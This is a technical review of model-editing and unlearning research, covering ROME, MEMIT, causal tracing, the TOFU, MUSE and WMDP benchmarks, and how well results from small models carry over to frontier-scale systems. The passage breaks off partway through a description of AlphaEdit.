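# How well model-editing and unlearning results from small models transfer to frontier systems

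## What these studies measure, and on which models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. What it learns in training is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. A developer may want to change one thing the model has learned because a fact has gone out of date, a person demands the deletion of private data, or the information would help someone build a weapon. But the weights aren't labeled, so the developer can't look up where that information is stored. Retraining the model without the offending data would work, but it would cost about as much as the original training.

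Model editing and unlearning both aim to avoid the expense of retraining a model. Model editing changes chosen facts or behaviours in a trained model while leaving the rest as it was. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen chosen data. Researchers have developed both almost entirely on models far smaller than frontier systems, and often on narrow or invented material. Frontier systems are the most capable models of their time, together with their tools and safeguards. How far the results transfer to them depends partly on what the experiments measured.

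### How a model holds a fact

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its hidden state, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the editing method ROME (rank-one model editing) and wrote the effect of one layer as a sum:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

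The attention part copies information from earlier tokens, so the end of a sentence about the Space Needle can use the name at its start. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix, W.

Meng and colleagues treated W as a memory. The earlier steps of the MLP turn the subject of the sentence into a key vector k, and the product Wk is the value that the memory returns, which pushes the model towards "Seattle". To edit the fact, they computed a new value v that makes the model answer "Paris", then changed W so that Wk = v while altering the values for other keys as little as possible. They used causal tracing to help choose the layer. This method corrupts the input, then restores single internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer.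 He, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* that it is still disputed whether facts are stored in so few places.

Most unlearning methods do not start from a location. They train the model further on a forget set, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set, on which performance must hold. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, give the usual objective, which training then minimises:

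loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The simplest method, gradient ascent, uses the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed as the forget loss. Each step makes the forget set less probable, while the retain term, weighted by α, trains the model to keep predicting everything else well.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes editing, which specifies the answer a model should give afterwards, from unlearning, which removes something without necessarily replacing it. This difference makes unlearning much harder to score. Some researchers require only that the forgotten material no longer appear, others want an explicit "I don't know", and others want the output of a model retrained without the forget set. This retraining is exact unlearning, but at today's model sizes it takes too much compute to be a routine check.

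### Scoring an edit

Meng and colleagues built the test set CounterFact, which has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to edit into the model, such as that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score makes the same comparison on reworded prompts to test whether the edit generalizes. The neighbourhood score measures locality, the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged, such as whether the model still gives physics as Robert Millikan's field after the edit to Curie.

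A single score can be misleading. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning (brief further training on the new statement) scored 100% on efficacy and 96.6% on paraphrases, but only 10.3% on neighbours, because it had spread the new answer to almost all similar subjects. ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9% on the same three measures.

The older test set zsRE, which consists of questions and answers with rewordings, measures locality less well because it checks facts on any topic, where damage rarely shows. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on these facts before editing, and between 23% and 25% after editing with each method Meng and colleagues tried.

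Results also depend on the rule for counting an answer as correct. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compared four editors on GPT-J, including MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once. On CounterFact, MEMIT ranked first with 0.866 when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, but last with 0.312 when each token of the answer had to be the model's top choice. Many studies also give the model the correct beginning of the answer while scoring the rest, which no user does. He et al. instead let the model write freely, and added a measure called portability, which tests whether the consequences of an edited fact change along with it.

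### Scoring unlearning

The most widely used unlearning test is TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors appear nowhere else, researchers can see what perfect forgetting would look like by fine-tuning a second copy of the original model on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute.

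The comparison uses a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question, this is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer, with an adjustment for length. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the distribution of truth ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the copy that was never trained on the forgotten authors. The p-value of that test is called the forget quality. Above the customary threshold of 0.05, the test does not detect a difference between the two models. None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried exceeded this threshold when forgetting two authors.

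Model utility, the score for what the model keeps, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so one measurement near zero makes the whole score low. Both model utility and forget quality are needed because a model that outputs gibberish gives right and wrong answers equally low probabilities, and so can score high on forget quality. *Revisiting the Past* also found in 2025 that forget quality is so sensitive, and so often very low, that it is hard to compare methods clearly.

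MUSE, by Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether, after unlearning, the model can still reproduce passages, answer questions about them, or show statistical traces of having trained on them. It also measures general performance and how well unlearning methods handle large forget sets and repeated requests.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, collected 4,157 multiple-choice questions to measure dangerous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Qiu and colleagues list the set with 3,668. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score near 25%. Its results on general tests should not drop. The questions measure dangerous knowledge indirectly, through precursors to dangerous information and closely related material, because publishing the information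 itself would defeat the purpose. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score is unlikely to help with a weapon, but that a high score does not show whether a model could combine the pieces.

A model can do well on any of these tests either because the knowledge was removed and would have to be learned again, or because it was only suppressed, so it is still in the weights and can return. Researchers usually distinguish the two by relearning, which means briefly training the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set and checking whether the rest comes back. Qiu and colleagues report that it often does. For models that never saw the data, researchers instead use the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training compute that an unfiltered baseline had used when it reached the same loss as the model under test.

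### The usual test models

Early editing research used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J. Both were still in use in 2025. Pohl and colleagues chose them because related work had used them and because MEMIT's developers had published the necessary settings only for these two models. Newer editing studies mostly use Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

After reviewing more than 180 papers, Qiu and colleagues concluded that unlearning experiments are largely limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The 2026 appendix to *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* explains that the reference models needed to compute MUSE scores were released only for Llama-2-7B, and that work on WMDP follows an early protocol built on Zephyr-7B. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, from November 2026, still reports TOFU results on a small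 Phi model and Llama-2-7B, the same pair used when TOFU was introduced almost three years earlier.

The largest models with downloadable weights now have about a trillion parameters, about 125 times as many as an 8-billion-parameter Llama and more than 600 times as many as GPT-2 XL.

### Size, design and task

The phrase "small to frontier" runs together three gaps, and an experiment that closes one of them may leave the others wide open.

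The most obvious difference between small models and frontier systems is size. The same procedure may give a different result on a larger model of the same design, and theory does not settle whether that result would be better or worse. A larger network may contain more redundancy, with several parts that can each produce the same answer, which would make removal harder. It may also have less entanglement between the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept, which would make removal cleaner.

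Models also differ in architecture and training. Many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. A method designed to edit a layer's single MLP therefore needs a way to choose among several. Many smaller models are distilled, meaning trained to imitate another model's outputs, and reasoning models go through further training that GPT-J never had. Researchers can study the effect of these differences by comparing models of the same size but different design. In 2024, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* ran ROME on 2,000 CounterFact records in two models of 2.8 billion parameters, the transformer Pythia and Mamba, which has no attention layers. He et al. compared a distilled reasoning model of 8 billion parameters with an ordinary Llama of the same size.

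The task gap gets less attention than it deserves. TOFU teaches a model about fictional authors in five passes of fine-tuning, shortly before the model has to forget them. *PULSE* (2025) points out that MUSE also tests only knowledge gained in fine-tuning. A frontier developer would more often need to remove knowledge that the model met thousands of times in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Maini and colleagues acknowledge the limitation but defend it because they expect deletion requests to come mainly from private people who appear in a handful of documents. That defense is reasonable for privacy, but it does not apply to removing knowledge of virology.

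In one study, knowledge added by fine-tuning was easier to unlearn than knowledge from pretraining, even at a fixed model size. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that take images as well as text. They paired real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and added the invented items by fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning method and settings, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the data, while the pretrained knowledge decayed much more slowly.

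They also offer a reason. For fine-tuned knowledge, a perfect solution certainly exists: the weights from before the fine-tuning. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier version to return to, and under their assumptions the loss on other knowledge is at least

μγ²/2K² − ε₀γ/K

where γ is the amount of forgetting required and K, μ and ε₀ are constants. The expression is positive only when γ exceeds 2Kε₀/μ. So the proof puts a price on substantial forgetting, one that grows roughly with the square of the amount, and leaves slight forgetting open.

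How often a fact appears in pretraining also affects how well it can be unlearned. Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, showing some ten times as often as others, and then unlearned questions about both groups. In the model with 20 million parameters, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the researchers prompted the model to complete the biographies, performance had dropped 20% more on the rare group than on the frequent group, so the model had kept some of the frequent facts even though it failed most questions about them. The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, for real facts whose frequency in that data differed at least a hundredfold.

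The ranking of methods may depend on the task. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) tested editing methods as unlearning tools on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Editing seemed to work better on pretrained knowledge, while standard unlearning seemed to work better on fine-tuned knowledge. Fine-tuning can also disturb the model before any unlearning begins. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), training on facts about new individuals erased much of what the model knew about earlier ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones.

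### Why size sweeps, and what they leave mixed up

A size sweep is the same experiment run on models of one family that differ mainly in parameter count. It is the best available evidence on the size gap because most other factors stay the same. The published ROME scores come from models in different families, so they don't isolate the effect of size. The paraphrase score rises from 96.4% on GPT-2 XL to 99.1% on the larger GPT-J, but GPT-J also runs its attention and MLP parts in parallel rather than in sequence, it was trained on different text, and Meng and colleagues tested it on 2,000 records instead of 7,500. Any of these could account for a difference of under three points.

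In some comparisons across model sizes, size is not the only difference between the models. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* tests its method on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the largest comes from a different release than the other two. The reported gains are 0.050, 0.097 and 0.045, respectively. The paper attributes the larger gain at 3 billion to the underlying method, which had produced too little forgetting at that size and so left more to correct.

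Krishnan and colleagues ran a much more controlled comparison across model sizes. They trained four models of 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters from scratch on the same biographies, for 100 passes each. Controlling the training this way meant using small models, the largest of which is nearly five thousand times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

They also used one learning rate, the size of each training step, for all four models, although the best rate depends on model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* fit models of 50 to 400 million parameters and found that the best learning rate falls roughly as the 0.31 power of parameter count, while the best batch size rises. If the same relation held for the biography models, the best rate would halve from the smallest to the largest, so at least one model trained at a rate that wasn't the best for its size. This probably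 did little harm, because all the models learned the biographies almost perfectly.

The learning rate used in the unlearning step can determine which method performs better. Chew and colleagues compared two methods, RMU and KL minimization, on one 7-billion-parameter model. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU performed clearly better and KL minimization appeared to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL minimization performed better by a wide margin. A study that compares model sizes at one fixed learning rate could therefore make a method appear to fail at scale when it only needed a different rate.

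If researchers tuned an unlearning method on their smallest model and used the same settings on larger ones, the method would be better tuned for the small model, and a weaker result at the larger sizes would be hard to interpret. Tuning every method at every size avoids this problem but multiplies the compute a sweep needs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a way to tune pretraining with less compute, by searching for the best settings at four sizes, fitting a curve through them, and taking every model's settings from the curve.

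Training data can also differ within a family. Larger models trained on more tokens have probably seen each fact more often, and evidence from Krishnan and colleagues suggests that this alone would make the fact harder to unlearn. Models can also start from different levels of recall after equal exposure. After the same fine-tuning on TOFU, Llama-2-7B reproduced the answers with an overlap score of 0.98 and the smaller Phi-1.5 with 0.87, so the larger model had more to unlearn. Krishnan and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each model's scores by their values before unlearning, which makes the curves comparable but cannot show how strongly each model had initially learned the fact.

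## Rewriting a single fact, and where facts are stored

Research on editing facts in language models still builds on two claims from Meng and colleagues. They showed that a small change to one weight matrix can rewrite a single fact, and they argued from causal tracing that the change works because the model stores the fact in that matrix. Later researchers repeated the edit and the tracing on other model families, and the claim that the edit works has held up much better than the claim about where the fact is stored.

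### Causal tracing, step by step

Causal tracing compares three runs of one model on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record the hidden state at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, which is usually enough to make the model lose the answer.
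3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back a single hidden state from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture.

The importance of the restored state is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.5 percentage points lost to the noise. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model's output is computed from there.

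To separate the two parts of a layer, they restored the outputs of either the MLPs or attention instead of the whole state. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, an early sign that no single layer holds the whole fact, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

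They also restored a state at the subject's last token while freezing the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference. A state from a low layer therefore seems to help only if the middle MLPs can still process it, whereas a state from a higher layer already contains what those MLPs add.

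Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorized about it. These outputs add up over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. This conjecture later helped explain why the traces were a poor guide to editing.

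### The edit as a least-squares problem

ROME edits W, the second matrix of one MLP. The keys of the facts that W already holds form the columns of a matrix K, and their values form the columns of a matrix V. The derivation assumes that training has made WK as close as possible to V in total squared error, which means that

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

With k as the key of the edited subject and v as its new value, the edit is a constrained least-squares problem:

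minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

A Lagrange multiplier, here a vector λ, turns the constraint into an extra term, and the best W′ satisfies

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes V, which is useful because nobody has a list of the stored values. With C as shorthand for KKᵀ, what remains is (W′ − W)C = λkᵀ, so

W′ = W + λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

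The formula for λ follows from requiring that W′k = v. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. C depends on the unknown keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated it from the MLP's activations on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Multiplying C by a constant leaves the edit unchanged, so the estimate only has to be correct up to scale.

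A small example shows what C does. The memory has two-dimensional keys and single numbers as values, where a positive value favours "Seattle" and a negative one favours "Paris". It holds five subjects. Four have the key (1, 0) and the value 1, and one has the key (0, 1) and the value 0. The matrix W = (1, 0) fits all five exactly. The Space Needle has the key (1, 1), so W gives it the value 1, and the edit should change that to −1.

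- Summing over the old keys gives a C with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- So C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25.
- λ = (−1 − 1) / 1.25 = −1.6.
- The change is −1.6 × (0.25, 1) = (−0.4, −1.6), so W′ = (0.6, −1.6).

The Space Needle now gets 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, as required. The four subjects that share a key fall from 1 to 0.6, which still indicates Seattle, while the fifth moves from 0 to −1.6. An edit that ignored C would subtract 1 from both entries of W and leave the four subjects at 0, which indicates neither answer. Its total squared error on the five old facts would be 5, compared with 3.2 for ROME. The formula changes W least in the directions that many keys share and most where few keys lie. In two dimensions the edit has to change some other fact, but the keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid this.

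In a real model, k and v also have to be computed. For k, Meng and colleagues averaged the MLP's inner activations at the subject's last token over short random texts that end with the subject. For v, they used gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. For GPT-2 XL, the whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

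### From 345 million to 6 billion parameters

Meng and colleagues summarized each test in one score, the harmonic mean of the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. ROME scored 87.4 on GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters), 88.2 on GPT-2 Large (774 million), 89.2 on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and 91.5 on GPT-J (6 billion). Across the three GPT-2 models, the edit does not weaken as size increases.

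Part of the rise, though, comes from the models' starting points. Before editing, GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J scored 75.7%, 78.1% and 83.0% on neighbours. ROME lowered these scores by 2.3, 2.7 and 4.1 points, so the larger models lost slightly more locality even as their combined scores rose. These differences are close to the measurement error.

Free text gives a different impression. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, while GPT-J still wrote about it as a game. Meng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's larger memory may explain the difference, but they chose the example by hand.

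"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tests edits to attention weights in GPT-2 XL, to check that the MLP is the right target. Both edits made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome on the original prompt. When the prompt asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the model with the ROME edit called it the symbol of Rome, while the one with the attention edit called it a symbol of France. This favours the MLP, but the attention edit used fine-tuning and the MLP edit used ROME's formula, so the difference may partly come from the method. Even a good ROME edit works in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Changing that completion needs a second edit.

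### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. On average, edits generalized best at the subject's last token around layer 18, close to the peak of the average MLP trace. Because both results are averages, they don't show that a fact whose own trace peaks at layer 20 is best edited at layer 20.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this separately for each fact. For 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs around each layer, restoring five layers at a time. They then made a separate edit for each fact at each of nine layers between the first and the last. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. They used regressions to see how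 much of the variance in this score the choice of layer explained, and how much more the fact's tracing effect at that layer explained.

For ROME, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13).

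Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects explain little about edit success with other editors too, which matters because ROME may be too reliable for this test. ROME's average rewrite score exceeded 96% at every layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The other editors were MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The researchers applied all four editors to five tasks, which included inserting a false fact, erasing a true one and strengthening a true one. Over these 20 combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left plenty unexplained, but tracing effects explained at most a further 3.2%.

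That maximum came from the one partly positive case, a task called Fact Forcing, which adds noise to the subject and trains the model to give the true answer anyway. The task has little practical use, but its input and goal match those of causal tracing. Tracing effects added 2.7% with fine-tuning of one layer and 3.2% with five, compared with at most 1.5% in the other four tasks. The relationship was statistically clear, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the trace to choose a layer.

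The main finding also held on GPT-2 XL, on the zsRE dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise. It also held for the 74 facts whose traces were strong in only a few layers, which should have been the easiest to locate. Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token. They warn that their conclusions may not extend to models larger than GPT-J.

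If an edit can work in many places, its success is also poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still listed editing studies among the strong evidence that MLPs store facts. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show why this inference is risky. They studied Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units within its attention layers). An earlier method had picked 16 heads as the place where the model represents truthfulness, and made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector at each. With that method, editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing random ones.

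Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads did as well as the chosen set, and about as well as training the attention output weights throughout the model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. The original 16 heads had seemed special largely because the earlier editing method was weak. These experiments tested truthfulness in attention heads rather than facts in MLPs, but a claim about MLPs that rests on successful edits needs the same control.

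Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer a more detailed explanation for the mismatch in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name for the model to complete a fact about it. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they let only a few layers process her name and filled the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

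In both LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one backup set of layers, usually longer and deeper in the model. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds when it changes a step the computation has to pass through, whether or not that step stores the fact. Because the two models are the same size, the experiment can't show whether larger models have more backups.

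### Other model families

Meng and colleagues had already applied causal tracing to models from GPT-2 Medium up to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They found the early MLP site at the subject's last token in every model, although its peak layer varied. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers also had a visible effect. The researchers suggested that these two models, which have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, might have to process the subject's name within a layer or two.

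In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They used 100 facts that the models predict correctly. Restoring clean activations pointed to early MLPs in most GPT and LLaMA models, but to early attention in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen.

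Their second experiment does not fit that contrast. They restored a clean state but kept either the attention or the MLP output corrupted in the layers where its effects were most concentrated, then measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Effect lost without attention | Effect lost without MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
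| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On this measure, the MLPs matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates the importance of attention, because information can take another route around a blocked attention layer. This is a good reason to doubt the low figures for attention, but not the high figures for the MLPs.

They therefore ran a third experiment, in which they set the attention or MLP output at the subject's last token to zero over five consecutive layers. They then measured what share of the model's 50 most likely tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In most Qwen models, this share fell sharply when they zeroed the attention output in early layers. But it also fell sharply in LLaMA-3.2-3B, though not in the 1B and 8B LLaMA models, and one of the distilled Qwen models gave inconsistent results.

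These data show no clear trend with size. Attention stands out in both small and large Qwen models, but within GPT-2 it stands out in Large and not in Medium. The number of layers doesn't explain the pattern either, because attention doesn't stand out in some models with few layers. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size, and none of these separated the models where attention stands out from those where it doesn't.

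*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared models trained by different methods instead. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides rather than only those to the left. The paper paired LLaMA-3-8B with the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, whose training started from Qwen's weights. In all four models, tracing pointed mainly to early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. In Qwen and Dream, early attention also made a secondary contribution.

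The effect at this site was weaker in the diffusion models. On facts that LLaDA and LLaMA answered with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak effect was 18% to 57% of LLaMA's. Results were broadly similar in three other pairs of models, although in the smallest diffusion model the effect peaked at the subject's first token.

### Reconciling the traces

Both studies find that early attention matters in Qwen. They disagree on whether it matters more than the MLPs, and the answer depends on the measure. Park and Jo restored ten layers at a time and reported the result as a share of the lost probability, while Choe and colleagues averaged the raw gains in probability.

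The width of the window can change the ranking. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that restoring several MLP layers together produces a sharper peak than restoring them one by one and adding up the effects. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the attention effect is concentrated in the fourth layer, so a wide window would probably increase it less than it would increase MLP effects spread over many layers.

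The results also depend on how the subject is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, the clear MLP peak in GPT-2 XL nearly disappeared. Across window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur in normal use, though they don't dismiss the noise results as an illusion. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds that the results are highly sensitive to the amount of noise and says the noise method was little used by then. Swapping subjects also has a limit, since it reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two subjects. Both newer studies used noise, so their MLP peaks may look sharper than they should, but this can't explain why the two studies disagree.

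These experiments also don't show that Qwen's early attention stores facts. Early attention is known to gather the tokens of a long name at its last token, where the MLPs can process them. That is not the whole explanation, because Qwen's attention effect remained when Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing with single-token subjects. But blocking attention in the first layers also changes the input to every later MLP, so a drop in recall doesn't show whether the attention or the MLPs held the information.

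The pattern seems to depend on which model a system was built from. DeepSeek's distilled models resemble the Qwen or LLaMA models they started from, and Dream kept Qwen's attention effect even after training with a different objective. This suggests that early training affects how a model retrieves facts more than later stages do. If so, a trace made on one model family would be weak evidence about another, even at the same size.

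### How well the edit carried over

Choe and colleagues recommend that editors of Qwen models target attention more than MLPs, but none of their three experiments changed a model's weights. Park and Jo did edit Qwen, using MEMIT on four adjacent MLP layers with 500 CounterFact facts in one batch. Qwen gave the new answer for all 500 and LLaMA for 494, compared with 486 for Dream and 454 for LLaDA. An editor can therefore change Qwen's answers without editing its early attention.

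Choosing which layers to edit was less straightforward. Park and Jo tried every group of four adjacent layers and found that layers 1–4 worked best in LLaMA, 4–7 in LLaDA and Dream, and 7–10 in Qwen. In LLaDA, the layers with strong traces were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the trace had faded. Three methods of locating facts gave closely matching results in Dream, so tracing error alone doesn't explain the weak correlation. In the small diffusion model whose trace peaked at the subject's first token, edits at that token succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last.

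These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. The average trace over many facts can indicate a region where edits tend to work, even though the trace of a particular fact is almost no help in choosing where to edit that fact. Even the average is unreliable, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

Choosing a good location also doesn't guarantee that an edit will work. This is hard to see on CounterFact because nearly all its answers are one token long. When Park and Jo used four-token answers from another dataset, success fell from 92% to 27% in LLaDA, but only from 98% to 89% in LLaMA. They had computed the edit to LLaDA with every answer token hidden, but the model reveals the tokens step by step. Including partly revealed answers when computing the new value v raised LLaDA's success to 73%, without changing which layers were edited.

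The edit transferred across model families and even to a different way of generating text, once its developers adapted it. Its rough location, an early-to-middle MLP at the subject's last token, also transferred. The evidence went against the claim that the edit works because it overwrites the place where the model stored the fact, and without that explanation there is no good way to predict the right layer for a new model. Trying many layers takes little compute at 8 billion parameters, the largest size edited in these studies, but more as models grow. Even the 20-billion-parameter model that Meng and colleagues traced is about fifty times smaller than the largest open models. None of the models in these studies has a mixture-of-experts design.

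## Editing thousands of facts in one model

A rank-one edit changes one fact, but keeping a model up to date would take thousands of them. In sequential editing, where researchers apply edits to the same model one after another, models with 6 to 8 billion parameters often broke down within a few thousand edits. Work since 2025 suggests that much of the damage came from how researchers applied the edits, although it had earlier looked like a limit of editing itself.

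### Why edits interfere

Because the keys of different facts overlap, each ROME edit also shifts other values a little, including those that earlier edits put there.

The two-dimensional memory from the Space Needle example shows this. After the first edit, W′ = (0.6, −1.6), and the output for the fifth subject, with key (0, 1), had moved from 0 to −1.6. A second ROME edit to repair the fifth subject adds (0, 1.6), which gives the matrix (0.6, 0). This returns the fifth subject to 0, but the Space Needle's output is now 0.6, which places it in Seattle again. The second edit didn't preserve the first because C counts only the original facts. The only matrix that satisfies both edits is (−1, 0), and it would move the other four subjects to Paris. Real models have more room for edits, but thousands of edits use it up.

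### Spreading a batch over several layers

MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), computes many edits together. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of V₁ their values, with K and C = KKᵀ standing for the old facts as before. ROME insisted that the new value be exact. MEMIT instead looks for the change Δ that minimises the error on new facts plus the disturbance to old ones:

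‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ, and therefore the update that *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) lists for each layer:

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In practice C also has a weight, and a larger weight protects old facts more. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used a weight of 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a LLaMA model, so even this basic trade-off needed a different setting for each model.

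For each fact, MEMIT finds the shift in the hidden state that produces the new answer, then spreads that shift over several neighbouring MLPs (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J) so that no single matrix has to change as much.

After writing 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J, MEMIT scored 96.7% on the edited questions and 89.7% on rewordings. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, against 27.0% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 21.0% on the edited questions and 0.9% on unrelated ones. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 69.6% on the edited questions. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* suggested that fine-tuning did better than ROME because it applied its objective only once, to all the facts together, a difference that later turned out to matter.

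MEMIT's advantage shrinks when the edits are made in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J sequentially with 2,000 CounterFact facts. With MEMIT, the model lost just over a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME, but its neighbourhood score still fell continuously, and some edits failed from the start.

### Keeping edits away from old knowledge

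*AlphaEdit* (2024) aimed to leave old facts exactly as they were. It multiplies each update by a projection matrix P chosen so that PK = 0. Then

(W + ΔP)K = WK

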